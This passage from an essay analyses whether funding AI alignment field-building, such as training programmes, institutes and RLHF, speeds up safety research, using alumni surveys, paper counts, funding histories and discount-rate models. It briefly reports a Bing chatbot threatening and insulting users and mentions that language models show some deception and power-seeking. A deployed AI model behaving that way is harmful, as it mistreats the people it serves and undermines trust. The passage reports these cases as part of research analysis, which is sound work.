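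### Objections to the models

Several readers doubted the assumed effects. One worked through the published code for the social and was surprised that a single event would make attendees' research 25% more relevant. The modellers explained that they had asked people who ran such programmes what participants worked on before and after, then applied the center's own relevance weights. They agreed that this process was far from perfect and said they would rather survey participants. They also said most of their inputs came second-hand "following a short moment of thought".

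They defended the ranking of the programmes for professionals, though, because the assumed shifts in relevance differed only by a factor of about two, while costs per person differed twentyfold. The reader they were answering replied that this supports the ranking only if the true shifts are that similar, and a workshop might change a hundred times as many people's research as a social does. The objection seems right, since nobody had measured the shift for either event.

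Others asked how one scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. The modellers had assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability who moves from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. That gives 100 QARYs, which adjustments for productivity and time reduce to 84. A scientist of average ability would produce about 8, or 17 per $1 million. The student group therefore looks slightly worse than hiring a scientist directly if the funder can find an exceptional one, and about eight times better otherwise.

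The modellers defended counting a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist by saying that few students become scientists, and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as a student. But citations accumulate with age, so they may exaggerate how much more a scientist does in a year.

The models are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for estimating a speed-up. To convert 150 QARYs into weeks of speed-up, a funder would need to measure the whole field's yearly output in QARYs, which means applying the same disputed weights to everyone in the field.

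### Counting alumni

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* bases its evaluation on the careers of the 342 people offered a place on BlueDot's 2022 course, which cost about £440 per student. In early 2024, BlueDot surveyed them and searched for them online, and found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety. It reports this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

BlueDot judged that 18 people were already working on AI safety when it accepted them, so the increase was 105. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had planned something else or had no career plans, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course. The count therefore falls from 123 to about 20. If everyone took up their place, the cost per researcher rises from about £1,200 to £7,500.

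The figure of 20 could be too high or too low. ChatGPT came out between the course and the survey, and it may have drawn some of the 20 into the field even without the course. But people who want to enter a field often don't manage it, and some of the 85 may have done so only because of the course.

BlueDot says it helped the 85 find good roles sooner, but doesn't estimate how much sooner. If each started six months earlier, the field gained about 43 researcher-years. The other 20 would add 100 researcher-years if they each worked for five years, so starting sooner could be a large part of the benefit.

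AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which looked at 101 participants in three online camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp but had at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. Eight of the 21 had no previous research experience in AI or a related field.

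Arb also surveyed alumni, and four of the 24 who answered, or 17%, said the camp was pivotal in getting them into alignment research. People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to answer such surveys. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't answer, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%. Arb settled on an estimate of 5% to 10%, which puts the cost of a new researcher between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, though Arb says the investigation was independent.

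Converting these researchers into QARYs adds more uncertainty. In the discussion under the assessment, one of its authors first estimated 333 QARYs per $1 million, assuming that a new researcher costs $30,000 and supplies ten discounted years of work. A commenter pointed out that, with a 20% yearly discount, even an endless career counts as only five years. The author corrected for this and also assumed that half the recruits would be engineers whose work could be ignored, which lowered the estimate to about 75. A three-year wait before the recruits started work would halve it again.

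In 2024, the mentoring programme MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of those 72, 78% were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. The share among all alumni could be from 36%, if none of those who didn't answer were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

The MATS alumni survey asked directly about time saved. Ten per cent of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" is vague and the two answers are not reported separately. One respondent said that the programme had slowed down their involvement in the field.

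MATS's newest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. According to the table of results, at least 83% of respondents in every recent cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation, though the accompanying summary gives a range of "50–80%+". MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact. In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but doesn't include a similar warning.

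### Who gets the credit

Even if everyone answered, alumni could be wrong about what they would otherwise have done. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated their risk of being scooped about ninefold, even though the question was about their own projects over the next few months. Alumni have to imagine several years of a different career, often at the request of people they like and may want a reference from.

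MATS's 2024 survey found that 30% of alumni would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, takes this as a sign that many were determined enough to reach the field without the programme. It might also mean that they expected to gain a lot from the programme, so it doesn't establish whether they would have reached the field without it.

Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. One alumnus commented on Arb's assessment that they had started with AI Safety Camp, taken BlueDot's course at the same time and then attended MATS twice. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the profiles of 647 alumni from nine research and policy fellowships and found that 139 (21%) had done at least one other fellowship. The true overlap is probably larger, because Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people often leave out the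 less prestigious programmes.

More than one programme can also claim credit for the same organisation. A founder of Apollo Research says it would not exist without MATS, and AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees among the camp's successes. Both programmes may deserve credit if Apollo needed both, but a funder who added up their successes would count Apollo twice.

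Some evaluators instead estimate a programme's share of the credit. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* covers a six-month careers programme based on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Staff scored each participant's expected contribution before and after the programme, and multiplied the change by the programme's estimated share of the credit. A participant whose score rose from 2 to 10, with 10% of the credit going to the programme, added 0.8 points to its total. The total for 21 participants was 22.8, and about four people accounted for most of it. Using shares makes double counting easier to spot but doesn't prevent it, since three programmes could each claim half the credit for the same career.

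A new alignment researcher may also take a job that somebody else would have done equally well. In the 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often named better research or technical skills as a benefit, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV had 30 and a mentor's reference had 21. Skills add to what the field can do, whereas a better CV may only help one applicant beat another, though it can also save the employer time in choosing.

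Thomas-Walters found that none of 17 programmes had published evidence on whether employers could have hired someone just as good. An easy way to start would be to ask hiring managers what they would have done without the successful candidate.

### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and only two had given the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define such roles. Funders may know more than they publish. According to MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results.

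Impact Academy, which was not among the 17, did follow up the best 30 applicants it had rejected, leaving out those already deeply involved in effective altruism. It offered them a $20 gift card to fill in a survey, and 14 did. Of these, 71% said they had changed their careers in ways that would do more good, compared with 92% of the participants. The apparent effect is therefore 21 percentage points rather than 92, and with so few people even that could be chance. The rejected applicants had also looked less promising when they applied, which makes the programme look more effective than it was. But the 14 who answered may have been unusually successful, which would make it look less effective.

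Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for acceptance, since programmes already have their scores and can look up most of their careers online. The two groups should be similar if score differences near the cut-off are mostly noise, and some evidence suggests they are. In MATS's analysis of its own selection (2026), applicants' submissions explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test that helped predict who got in did not predict the ratings.

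A lottery among such applicants would be better still, because it would be a randomised trial. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. It could accept its clear favourites as usual and fill the remaining places by lottery.

A lottery could also measure the speed-up in careers directly. Suppose 60% of the winners work in alignment after one year, and the losers reach 60% a year later. The programme has then brought careers forward by a year without adding anyone to the field in the long run. If the losers never get beyond 40%, the programme has also added people to the field.

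One round would give only a rough estimate. If 70% of 60 winners and 50% of 60 losers were in the field after 18 months, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 17 points. Pooling four such rounds would halve that margin.

Some applicants who lost the lottery would also get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The lottery would therefore measure the effect of one offer while the programme keeps running, not the effect of closing it. As with the counties that competed for colleges, the gap between winners and losers would overstate the total gain if winners took jobs that losers would otherwise have had.

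Training and outreach programmes can be tested in randomised trials. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two such trials by AAC, a careers organisation for animal advocates. One tested its careers advice and the other tested a nine-week online course. Both trials ran into practical difficulties, and AAC doesn't consider the results very conclusive.

Kidd objects that MATS depends on volunteer mentors, who choose their own participants and want only the best. Kidd adds that wasting a top mentor's time could do harm if transformative AI is a few years away, and that the programme's most important results take six to 18 months to appear. Kidd also says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, not to recruit people who would never have joined. But that makes a comparison more useful, since it could show how much sooner participants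 enter the field. Kidd has written elsewhere that many rejected applicants are already very proficient researchers or engineers, so there should be good people to compare participants with.

Someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, raised a different problem. They said the top three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and neither a lottery for the last places nor a comparison around the cut-off would include them. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar comment from someone else, argued that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to the others. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Speeding someone up even slightly could be very valuable if they go on to start a research group.

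Looking back at earlier applicants would avoid most of Kidd's objections, because it would not change how mentors choose people. MATS has run since 2021, so enough time has passed to see what became of most of those applicants. The main difficulty is that before 2026 each research group mostly reviewed its own applicants, so a near miss in one group may not have been a near miss in another.

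## The record of the alignment field since 2000

The history of the alignment field is long enough for early investments to have produced results or faded, whereas most programme evaluations cover too short a period for that. But there is no record of how the field would have developed without those investments.

### The early institutes

The Singularity Institute opened in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with enough money from the entrepreneur James Martin to pay a few people for three years.

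FHI did not begin as an AI institute. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls from his time there that it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, who sometimes worked on less relevant topics for funding. They studied the ethics of human enhancement with European Union money, and later an insurer paid £0.9 million for work on the risks of flawed catastrophe models. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom published the bestseller *Superintelligence* in 2014. The main income sources Sandberg lists before the large grants total about £4.4 million, only part of which paid for AI work.

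Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI's staff grew to about 40. But Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI never spent a large part of the second grant. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports complaints from both sides. FHI's staff once needed 308 emails to get a small grant paid into their account. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, wrote when he resigned in 2021 that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

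A funder who counted the whole £13.3 million as new research capacity would have greatly overestimated the increase. FHI's closure may have hurt the field less than it hurt Oxford, because FHI's largest team had already left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and many of the junior researchers continued their careers elsewhere.

Other organisations had opened by then. Stuart Russell, who gave the main talk at a conference FHI hosted in 2013, started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety researchers by 2017, when they together published a paper on learning from human preferences. Anthropic and Redwood Research opened in 2021, and the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023.

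### Counting people, papers and money

The best count of people working on AI safety dates from 2025. Its compiler searched for AI safety organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the number of safety staff at each from its website. The total was about 600 full-time staff in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in the compiler's 2022 estimate. A curve fitted to the data since 2010 shows the number of technical staff growing by 21% a year.

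That rate is unreliable. The published list gives only one staff figure and one founding year for each organisation, so the curve apparently includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company opened. This would make the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The list also includes one organisation, Apart Research, twice. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed, and that the count missed many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label.

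Papers have grown much faster. For a count published in 2026, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. It classified 2,328 of them as AI safety:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
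| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

This count leaves out the reports, blog posts and workshop papers in which safety researchers publish much of their work, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is unclear. Even so, the number of papers more than doubled in an average year between 2019 and 2025. In the earlier model of a growing field, a lasting 10% increase in research brings distant results forward by up to six months if the field grows 21% a year, but by only about seven weeks if it grows as fast as the number of papers did.

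Reliable funding totals are harder to find. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that collects other people's estimates, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team alone gave away more than that in 2025, so either funding rose sharply or the two figures cover different things.

### People and ideas from the early institutes

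Many people who now lead alignment work came through FHI or the circles around it. Jan Leike worked there, then helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, led alignment at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans helped create a test of whether models answer truthfully, which developers still use. Chris Olah (then at Google), Amanda Askell (then a philosophy student) and Buck Shlegeris (then an engineer at PayPal) attended a 2015 effective altruism conference. Olah later co-founded Anthropic and did more than anyone to start mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Askell now shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Shlegeris helped found Redwood.

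The institutes also reached founders and funders. Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Elon Musk also praised the book, and made what Ough describes as the first major donation for work on AI safety. FHI researchers spoke to the UK parliament, and some of its junior staff worked in government on secondment. By the 2025 count, the UK's institute had about 75 people working on AI safety. FHI may have made that institute more likely, but it was founded after the release of ChatGPT and a great deal of public alarm.

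Tracing careers backwards like this has the same weakness as writing histories only of fields that took off. Leike might have reached alignment by another route, or somebody else might have done the work. A topic that hardly anyone outside the dedicated organisations has taken up would be better evidence. AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, may be one. Redwood pioneered it, and only nine of the 2,328 conference papers are about it. Some control research appears elsewhere, but there is little sign in the conference papers that the wider field was about to start it.

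### Growth that followed capable models

Companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment research. A chatbot that insults customers or ignores instructions is hard to sell, and buyers may want to know why a model made a decision. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous AI familiar decades earlier, so that idea didn't depend on the institutes either.

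The timing also suggests that capable models drove most of the growth. Safety papers were still rare in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Most of the new work came from outside the dedicated field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked did. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, while the number of other papers grew about two hundredfold. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, which is too few to change the pattern.

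Some of the outsiders may have come because the early institutes had made the problems clear and respectable, which would count as crowding in. Commercial need also can't easily explain why some companies do so much more alignment research than others. In one rough search of citations to interpretability papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked ahead of OpenAI, and all three ranked far ahead of the rest. All three had early ties to people who worried about AI risk.

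Early investment in research capacity probably affected who leads the field and which topics it studies more than how large it is now. A funder in 2010 could have helped decide what the first few dozen researchers worked on, but most of the people now writing safety papers would probably have entered the field anyway once models became impressive.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widely used result of alignment research. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to give answers the second one scores highly.

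Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with feedback from an algorithm, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. The first project, on simple simulated tasks and games, went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. A follow-up made the method nearly ready for products. Christiano had expected to finish the first version by mid-2018, and says his schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

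Christiano thinks RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". The team developed it before it mattered much commercially, and others would have done so once it became commercially important. He names John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, as someone who would have found RLHF or something equally good. The benefit of doing it early was an earlier start on harder problems, such as how to supervise a model whose work people can't easily check.

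Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, disagrees. He points out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF independently of OpenAI. Anthropic had, but with many of the same people. This resembles the test for multiple discovery, and no second team appeared. But the test is weak here because OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method in 2017, so anyone who used it later would have been copying. A company that saw no commercial need for it yet also had little reason to hurry.

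OpenAI's larger team started on language models in 2018 and had a nearly finished method by the start of 2021. If another company had started when GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and worked at the same pace, it would have reached the same point in 2023, more than two years later. With better models and more money it would probably have worked faster, so starting early plausibly sped up the work by roughly one to two years.

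Alignment research as a whole gained less than that. Christiano thinks the strongest argument against his work is that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models as large as GPT-3 and started working only on later ones. He had expected methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to become interesting on much smaller models, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers therefore spent some of the time that RLHF saved waiting for better models, and a funder could not have shortened the wait by hiring more alignment researchers.

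Researchers also disagree about whether RLHF made AI safer. Habryka worries that it makes unsafe models look safe, and that it helped companies sell them. Christiano replies that people learn more about a method's failures by building it than by arguing about it, and that companies would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes.

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much RLHF hastened AI are closer than their argument suggests. Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI, including early language-model training and RLHF, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka argued that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. He estimated total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so this was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT might have brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka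 thought 8 to 16 weeks.

They disagreed most about what companies would have used instead of RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have been about as successful if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, because most of the excitement came from better underlying models and a free chat page. A few months later, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, so Habryka took the chatbot's behavior as evidence that the alternatives were much worse. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, because earlier models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Bing did.

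### Did safety advocates hasten AI itself?

A wider version of this dispute arose when Habryka's organisation closed the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace for alignment researchers in Berkeley. The offices opened in August 2021 and cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Between 500 and 600 people used them, and one visitor reported learning alignment skills more than three times as fast there. In Habryka and Pace (2023), *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*, Habryka writes that he no longer trusted the community he was helping to grow. He thinks the community played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had a "quite large" effect on when advanced AI would arrive.

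One reader estimated that the community had brought advanced AI forward by about five years in expectation. Another had assumed people meant ten to 40 years, and would not give up the whole history of LessWrong to undo a speedup of five. Habryka put the chance that the speedup was more than ten years at about 3%, reasoning that computing would have become cheap enough within a decade for somebody else to try the same methods.

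The lowest estimate in the Lightcone discussion came from a reader who expected a world without the community to reach advanced AI less than four years after ours. The reader argued that video games and other industries would have kept improving computer chips anyway, so even if the community had started serious work on general AI ten years early, latecomers would have had much better hardware and could have repeated most of the progress quickly.

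In one imagined history of such a world, nobody takes general AI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Cloud companies quietly sell language models as office software. Models reach roughly the level of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and GPT-4 in 2026, about three years later than in reality, then catch up quickly because chips are cheaper and better. The companies fix embarrassing errors one at a time and call it "variance control". Nobody treats safety as urgent until 2028, when AI systems already run much of the economy.

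The story's author admits that it is not evidence. One reader thought the difference by 2025 would have been only six months to a year, with less attention to alignment, because so many people were already trying to build thinking machines. The author replied that technologies can stall when nobody is excited about them, as solar power did in the 1970s and 1980s.

None of these people had a model or data that could settle the matter, and they chose to join a discussion about whether their own community had done harm. Estimates of five years or more seem too high, because they give little weight to the companies and researchers who would have noticed the same opportunities. But even one year would be longer than most leads alignment funders can hope to buy. The effect also probably depends on what a funder pays for. Connecting the founders of an AI company with investors could hasten AI far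 more than paying a theorist's salary. Training can also go wrong. In 2025, three people left Epoch AI, a research group that safety funders had supported, to start a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

### Would other funders step in now?

The closure of the Lightcone offices offers a little evidence about how funders respond to each other. According to one reader of the announcement, the organisations that worked there raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the funders who had supported the old one. If so, paying to keep the old office open would have saved the field very little time. But the new office still used money that those funders could have spent on something else.

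The field has depended on very few funders. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* names three main sources of Lightcone's money in 2022: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the FTX Future Fund, which disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. In the count of conference papers, 120 acknowledged Open Philanthropy, ten acknowledged the Long-Term Future Fund, and eight acknowledged the Future of Life Institute. For years, whether another funder would step in depended largely on what Open Philanthropy would do.

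There are more possible funders now. Governments and AI companies employ safety researchers and give grants to outsiders, as the UK's AI Security Institute does through its Alignment Project. Meta started an alignment team in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity, is closing because its managers decided to step back. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that has full-time staff and focuses mainly on AI safety and governance. Applicants the old fund would have supported can therefore probably still apply somewhere, perhaps after a delay.

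The largest change may come from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's valuation earlier in 2026, that was about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Nobody knows how much will go to alignment, or when. If a tenth of the money went to alignment over ten years, that would be about $380 million a year, roughly three times the estimate for all philanthropic funding in 2024.

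Money on that scale would make catch-up faster and displacement more common, but not for everyone. One guide for charities seeking some of it advises them to become "legibly excellent", so that the evaluators and donors whom AI company staff already trust will recommend them. If the new donors follow these recommendations, they will often want to fund the same groups as existing funders. A well-known training programme could probably replace a lost grant within months, whereas a theorist with an unfashionable idea and no reputation might have to leave the field.

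## Whether a year of research is worth more early or late

The researchers who built on RLHF spent part of their early years waiting for models large enough to test their ideas on. They might have achieved more in the same number of years if they had started later. But people who join a field early can recruit and train others, who together do far more research than the first few could alone. The value of early investment depends on which effect is larger.

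### Ord's case for building capacity first

Toby Ord considered both effects in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The essay is about when people should work on reducing existential risks, which include human extinction and comparable disasters.

Ord's reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, meaning that people understand distant threats less well than close ones. Somebody might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers will also know more and have better tools.

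Four other effects favour starting early. Course setting matters more early because a field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if somebody notices sooner. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, pays off for longer if it comes early. Growth compounds, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast might change the movement's values or make it collapse. Finally, some research involves a long series of steps that must be done one after another, so it has to start early to finish in time.

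Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much value. If both factors are relative to later research, early growth work was worth a hundred times as much as early direct research. Ord gives no data for either factor.

The essay concludes that early effort should go mostly to building capacity, and later effort to research on specific risks. Money, influence and skilled people are useful whatever the final problem turns out to be, so being unable to foresee that problem matters less when building them up. In a survey Ord cites, the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, then about 25 years away. Ord suggested that the best career advice might shift over that time from building the movement to gathering flexible resources,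 and then to specialist technical work.

Ord allowed for some early direct research, because it can show whether a risk is credible, make the subject respectable to academics and help with fundraising. Early research institutes fit this description fairly well. The field's history only partly supports Ord's advice. Many people from the early institutes now lead alignment teams, but RLHF was early direct research, and it became the field's most widely used result.

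A curator at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, featured the essay again in 2026 and asked whether people had allocated their resources correctly since it was published. One commenter hesitated to question "a pretty marked success" but thought the community lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. They also thought it had several times drained resources from things that were growing well. Another wished the community had invested in growth as the School for Moral Ambition has, which persuaded Harvard students to consider careers that do more good. A third said their answer mostly reflected a belief that people who expect advanced AI soon dominate the discussion too much. The first two comments support Ord's advice, but they concern effective altruism as a whole, and alignment may have had different needs.

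### A 20% discount rate

The Center for AI Safety values early research more highly than Ord does because its models of field-building programmes discount later research by 20% a year (the *research discount rate*). The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

The modellers justify this rate by noting that many subfields of machine learning grow exponentially at first, and that one researcher can influence a field of three people much more than a field of 300. They think mechanistic interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. They consider even a 30% rate plausible.

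Small differences in the annual discount rate matter a lot over the eight years or so that a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD. At 20%, research done eight years from now is worth 17% (0.8^8) of research done today, so it takes about six research years then to equal one now. At 30%, it takes about 17. If research instead becomes 20% *more* valuable each year, it takes only 0.23. The student's future research, relative to research today, is therefore worth 26 times as much under 20% growth as under a 20% discount.

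This matters to funders of research capacity because training produces most of its research late. On Ord's argument, training is worth most when it comes early, because it helps the field grow. But applying the discount rate lowers the estimated value of that same training, because the research it produces counts for less the later it arrives.

The justification for the 20% rate fits people who start a new research agenda better than people who join an existing one. The founder of a subfield may make all of its later growth happen sooner, but its 300th researcher probably doesn't. The gain in researchers also disappears once a subfield reaches its final size. A single rate for all alignment research therefore probably overvalues early work on established topics, though the rate may be about right or too low for the first work on a neglected topic.

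Some researchers think the most useful safety work needs more advanced models, or ideas that nobody has yet. One alignment researcher has argued that most of the safety community's work is at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. If a year of research close to a catastrophe is worth two years now, gaining six months then makes up for losing a year today.

The Center for AI Safety's modellers reply that language models already show some deception and power-seeking, so researchers can study these problems on a small scale. They also expect tests and benchmarks to remain useful even if the design of AI systems changes. They accept that better models make some research more relevant, but think this matters less than the growth of the field. Christiano found that debate needed much larger models than he had expected, which is a reason to be wary of relying on small ones.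 Funders could reasonably use a positive discount rate for benchmarks and a negative one for methods that work only on advanced models.

### Preparing for an early arrival

Ord's 2014 advice assumed that there would probably be decades for added capacity to produce results. Cotton-Barratt replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that AI's arrival date is uncertain, and that this favours more direct research now. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on its safety can help, so each does a larger share of the total work than if it arrives late and many others have time to join. With logarithmic returns, the chance that a little more work solves the problem is inversely proportional to the total work done before the deadline.

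The model compares work for "AI soon", meaning within 20 years of 2015, with work for "AI later", meaning in the 50 years after that. The relative value of the two is

The expected value of today's research in scenarios where advanced AI arrives soon, relative to scenarios where it arrives later, is roughly (probability of soon / probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon / relevance to later) × (total work if later / total work if soon).

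Researchers at FHI gave a rough estimate of each ratio. A fourth ratio belongs to a second model, in which every increase in past work raises future work by the same percentage.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon to AI later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before the deadline, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
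| Work already done by 2015, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The first model multiplies the first three medians and gives 3.3, so an extra unit of direct work for an early arrival was worth about three times as much as one for a late arrival, even though an early arrival seemed much less likely. The second model multiplies the first and last medians and gives 0.66, so when only growth counts, work for a late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work for an early one. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

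The estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Combining the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and the highest give about 150. The estimates do suggest that neither kind of work should get all the money. Cotton-Barratt also gives a psychological reason why people may neglect early scenarios. If an early arrival has a 1% chance, 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for it will look as if they wasted their time.

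An early arrival of transformative AI no longer seems unlikely. In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. This is close to the 2040 median from 2014, though the two forecasts define the threshold differently. More than a decade of the time available for building capacity has passed since then. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters Ord discusses, gives a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

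These forecasts also imply a discount rate, because research that arrives after transformative AI is too late. Ord sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its expected value, a discount of about 4% a year. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that takes four years loses half its expected value, a discount of about 16% a year. Someone with that forecast could get close to the Center for AI Safety's 20% rate without any argument about growth.

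Ord's 2026 essay gives a reason for early direct work that the 2014 essay did not, because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But Ord still defends slow projects such as founding a research field or training students. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the uncertain deadline, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

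### Steps that have to come in order

Extra researchers can't always make up for a late start. Ord compares research with a long serial depth to a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Alignment researchers may have to train a model, find out how a safety method fails on it, design a better method and then train again. Ten teams working at once can try ten methods, but they still have to see how those methods fail before they can use the results to design better ones.

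Suppose a result needs two years of steps in a fixed order, followed by 400 researcher-years of work that people can divide up freely. A field of 200 researchers takes two years for each part, or four years altogether. A field of 2,000 takes 2.2 years, so ten times as many researchers cut the time by less than half.

If a small team finishes the ordered steps beforehand, the result arrives two years sooner in both fields. If the team instead does 40 researcher-years of the divisible work, the result arrives about ten weeks sooner in the small field and one week sooner in the large one. Early divisible work saves less time in a larger field because more people can share that work later, but early work on the ordered steps saves just as much time unless later researchers can do those steps faster.

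Training also has to happen in sequence. A mentor needs years of research experience before teaching others well, and those students need years before they can become mentors. A funder who doubles the budget the year before the deadline can't hire people with five years' experience if nobody started training them five years earlier. This is a better argument for building capacity early than for writing papers early, because experience remains useful if the research agenda changes.

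Serial depth was the effect Ord was least sure about. The business examples Ord knew of lasted a couple of years at most, which is a reason to start some research before the last year but hardly a reason to start decades ahead. It is also hard to tell in advance which steps matter, and a team that spends two years on the first steps of the wrong method saves no time.

### How much research AI systems now do

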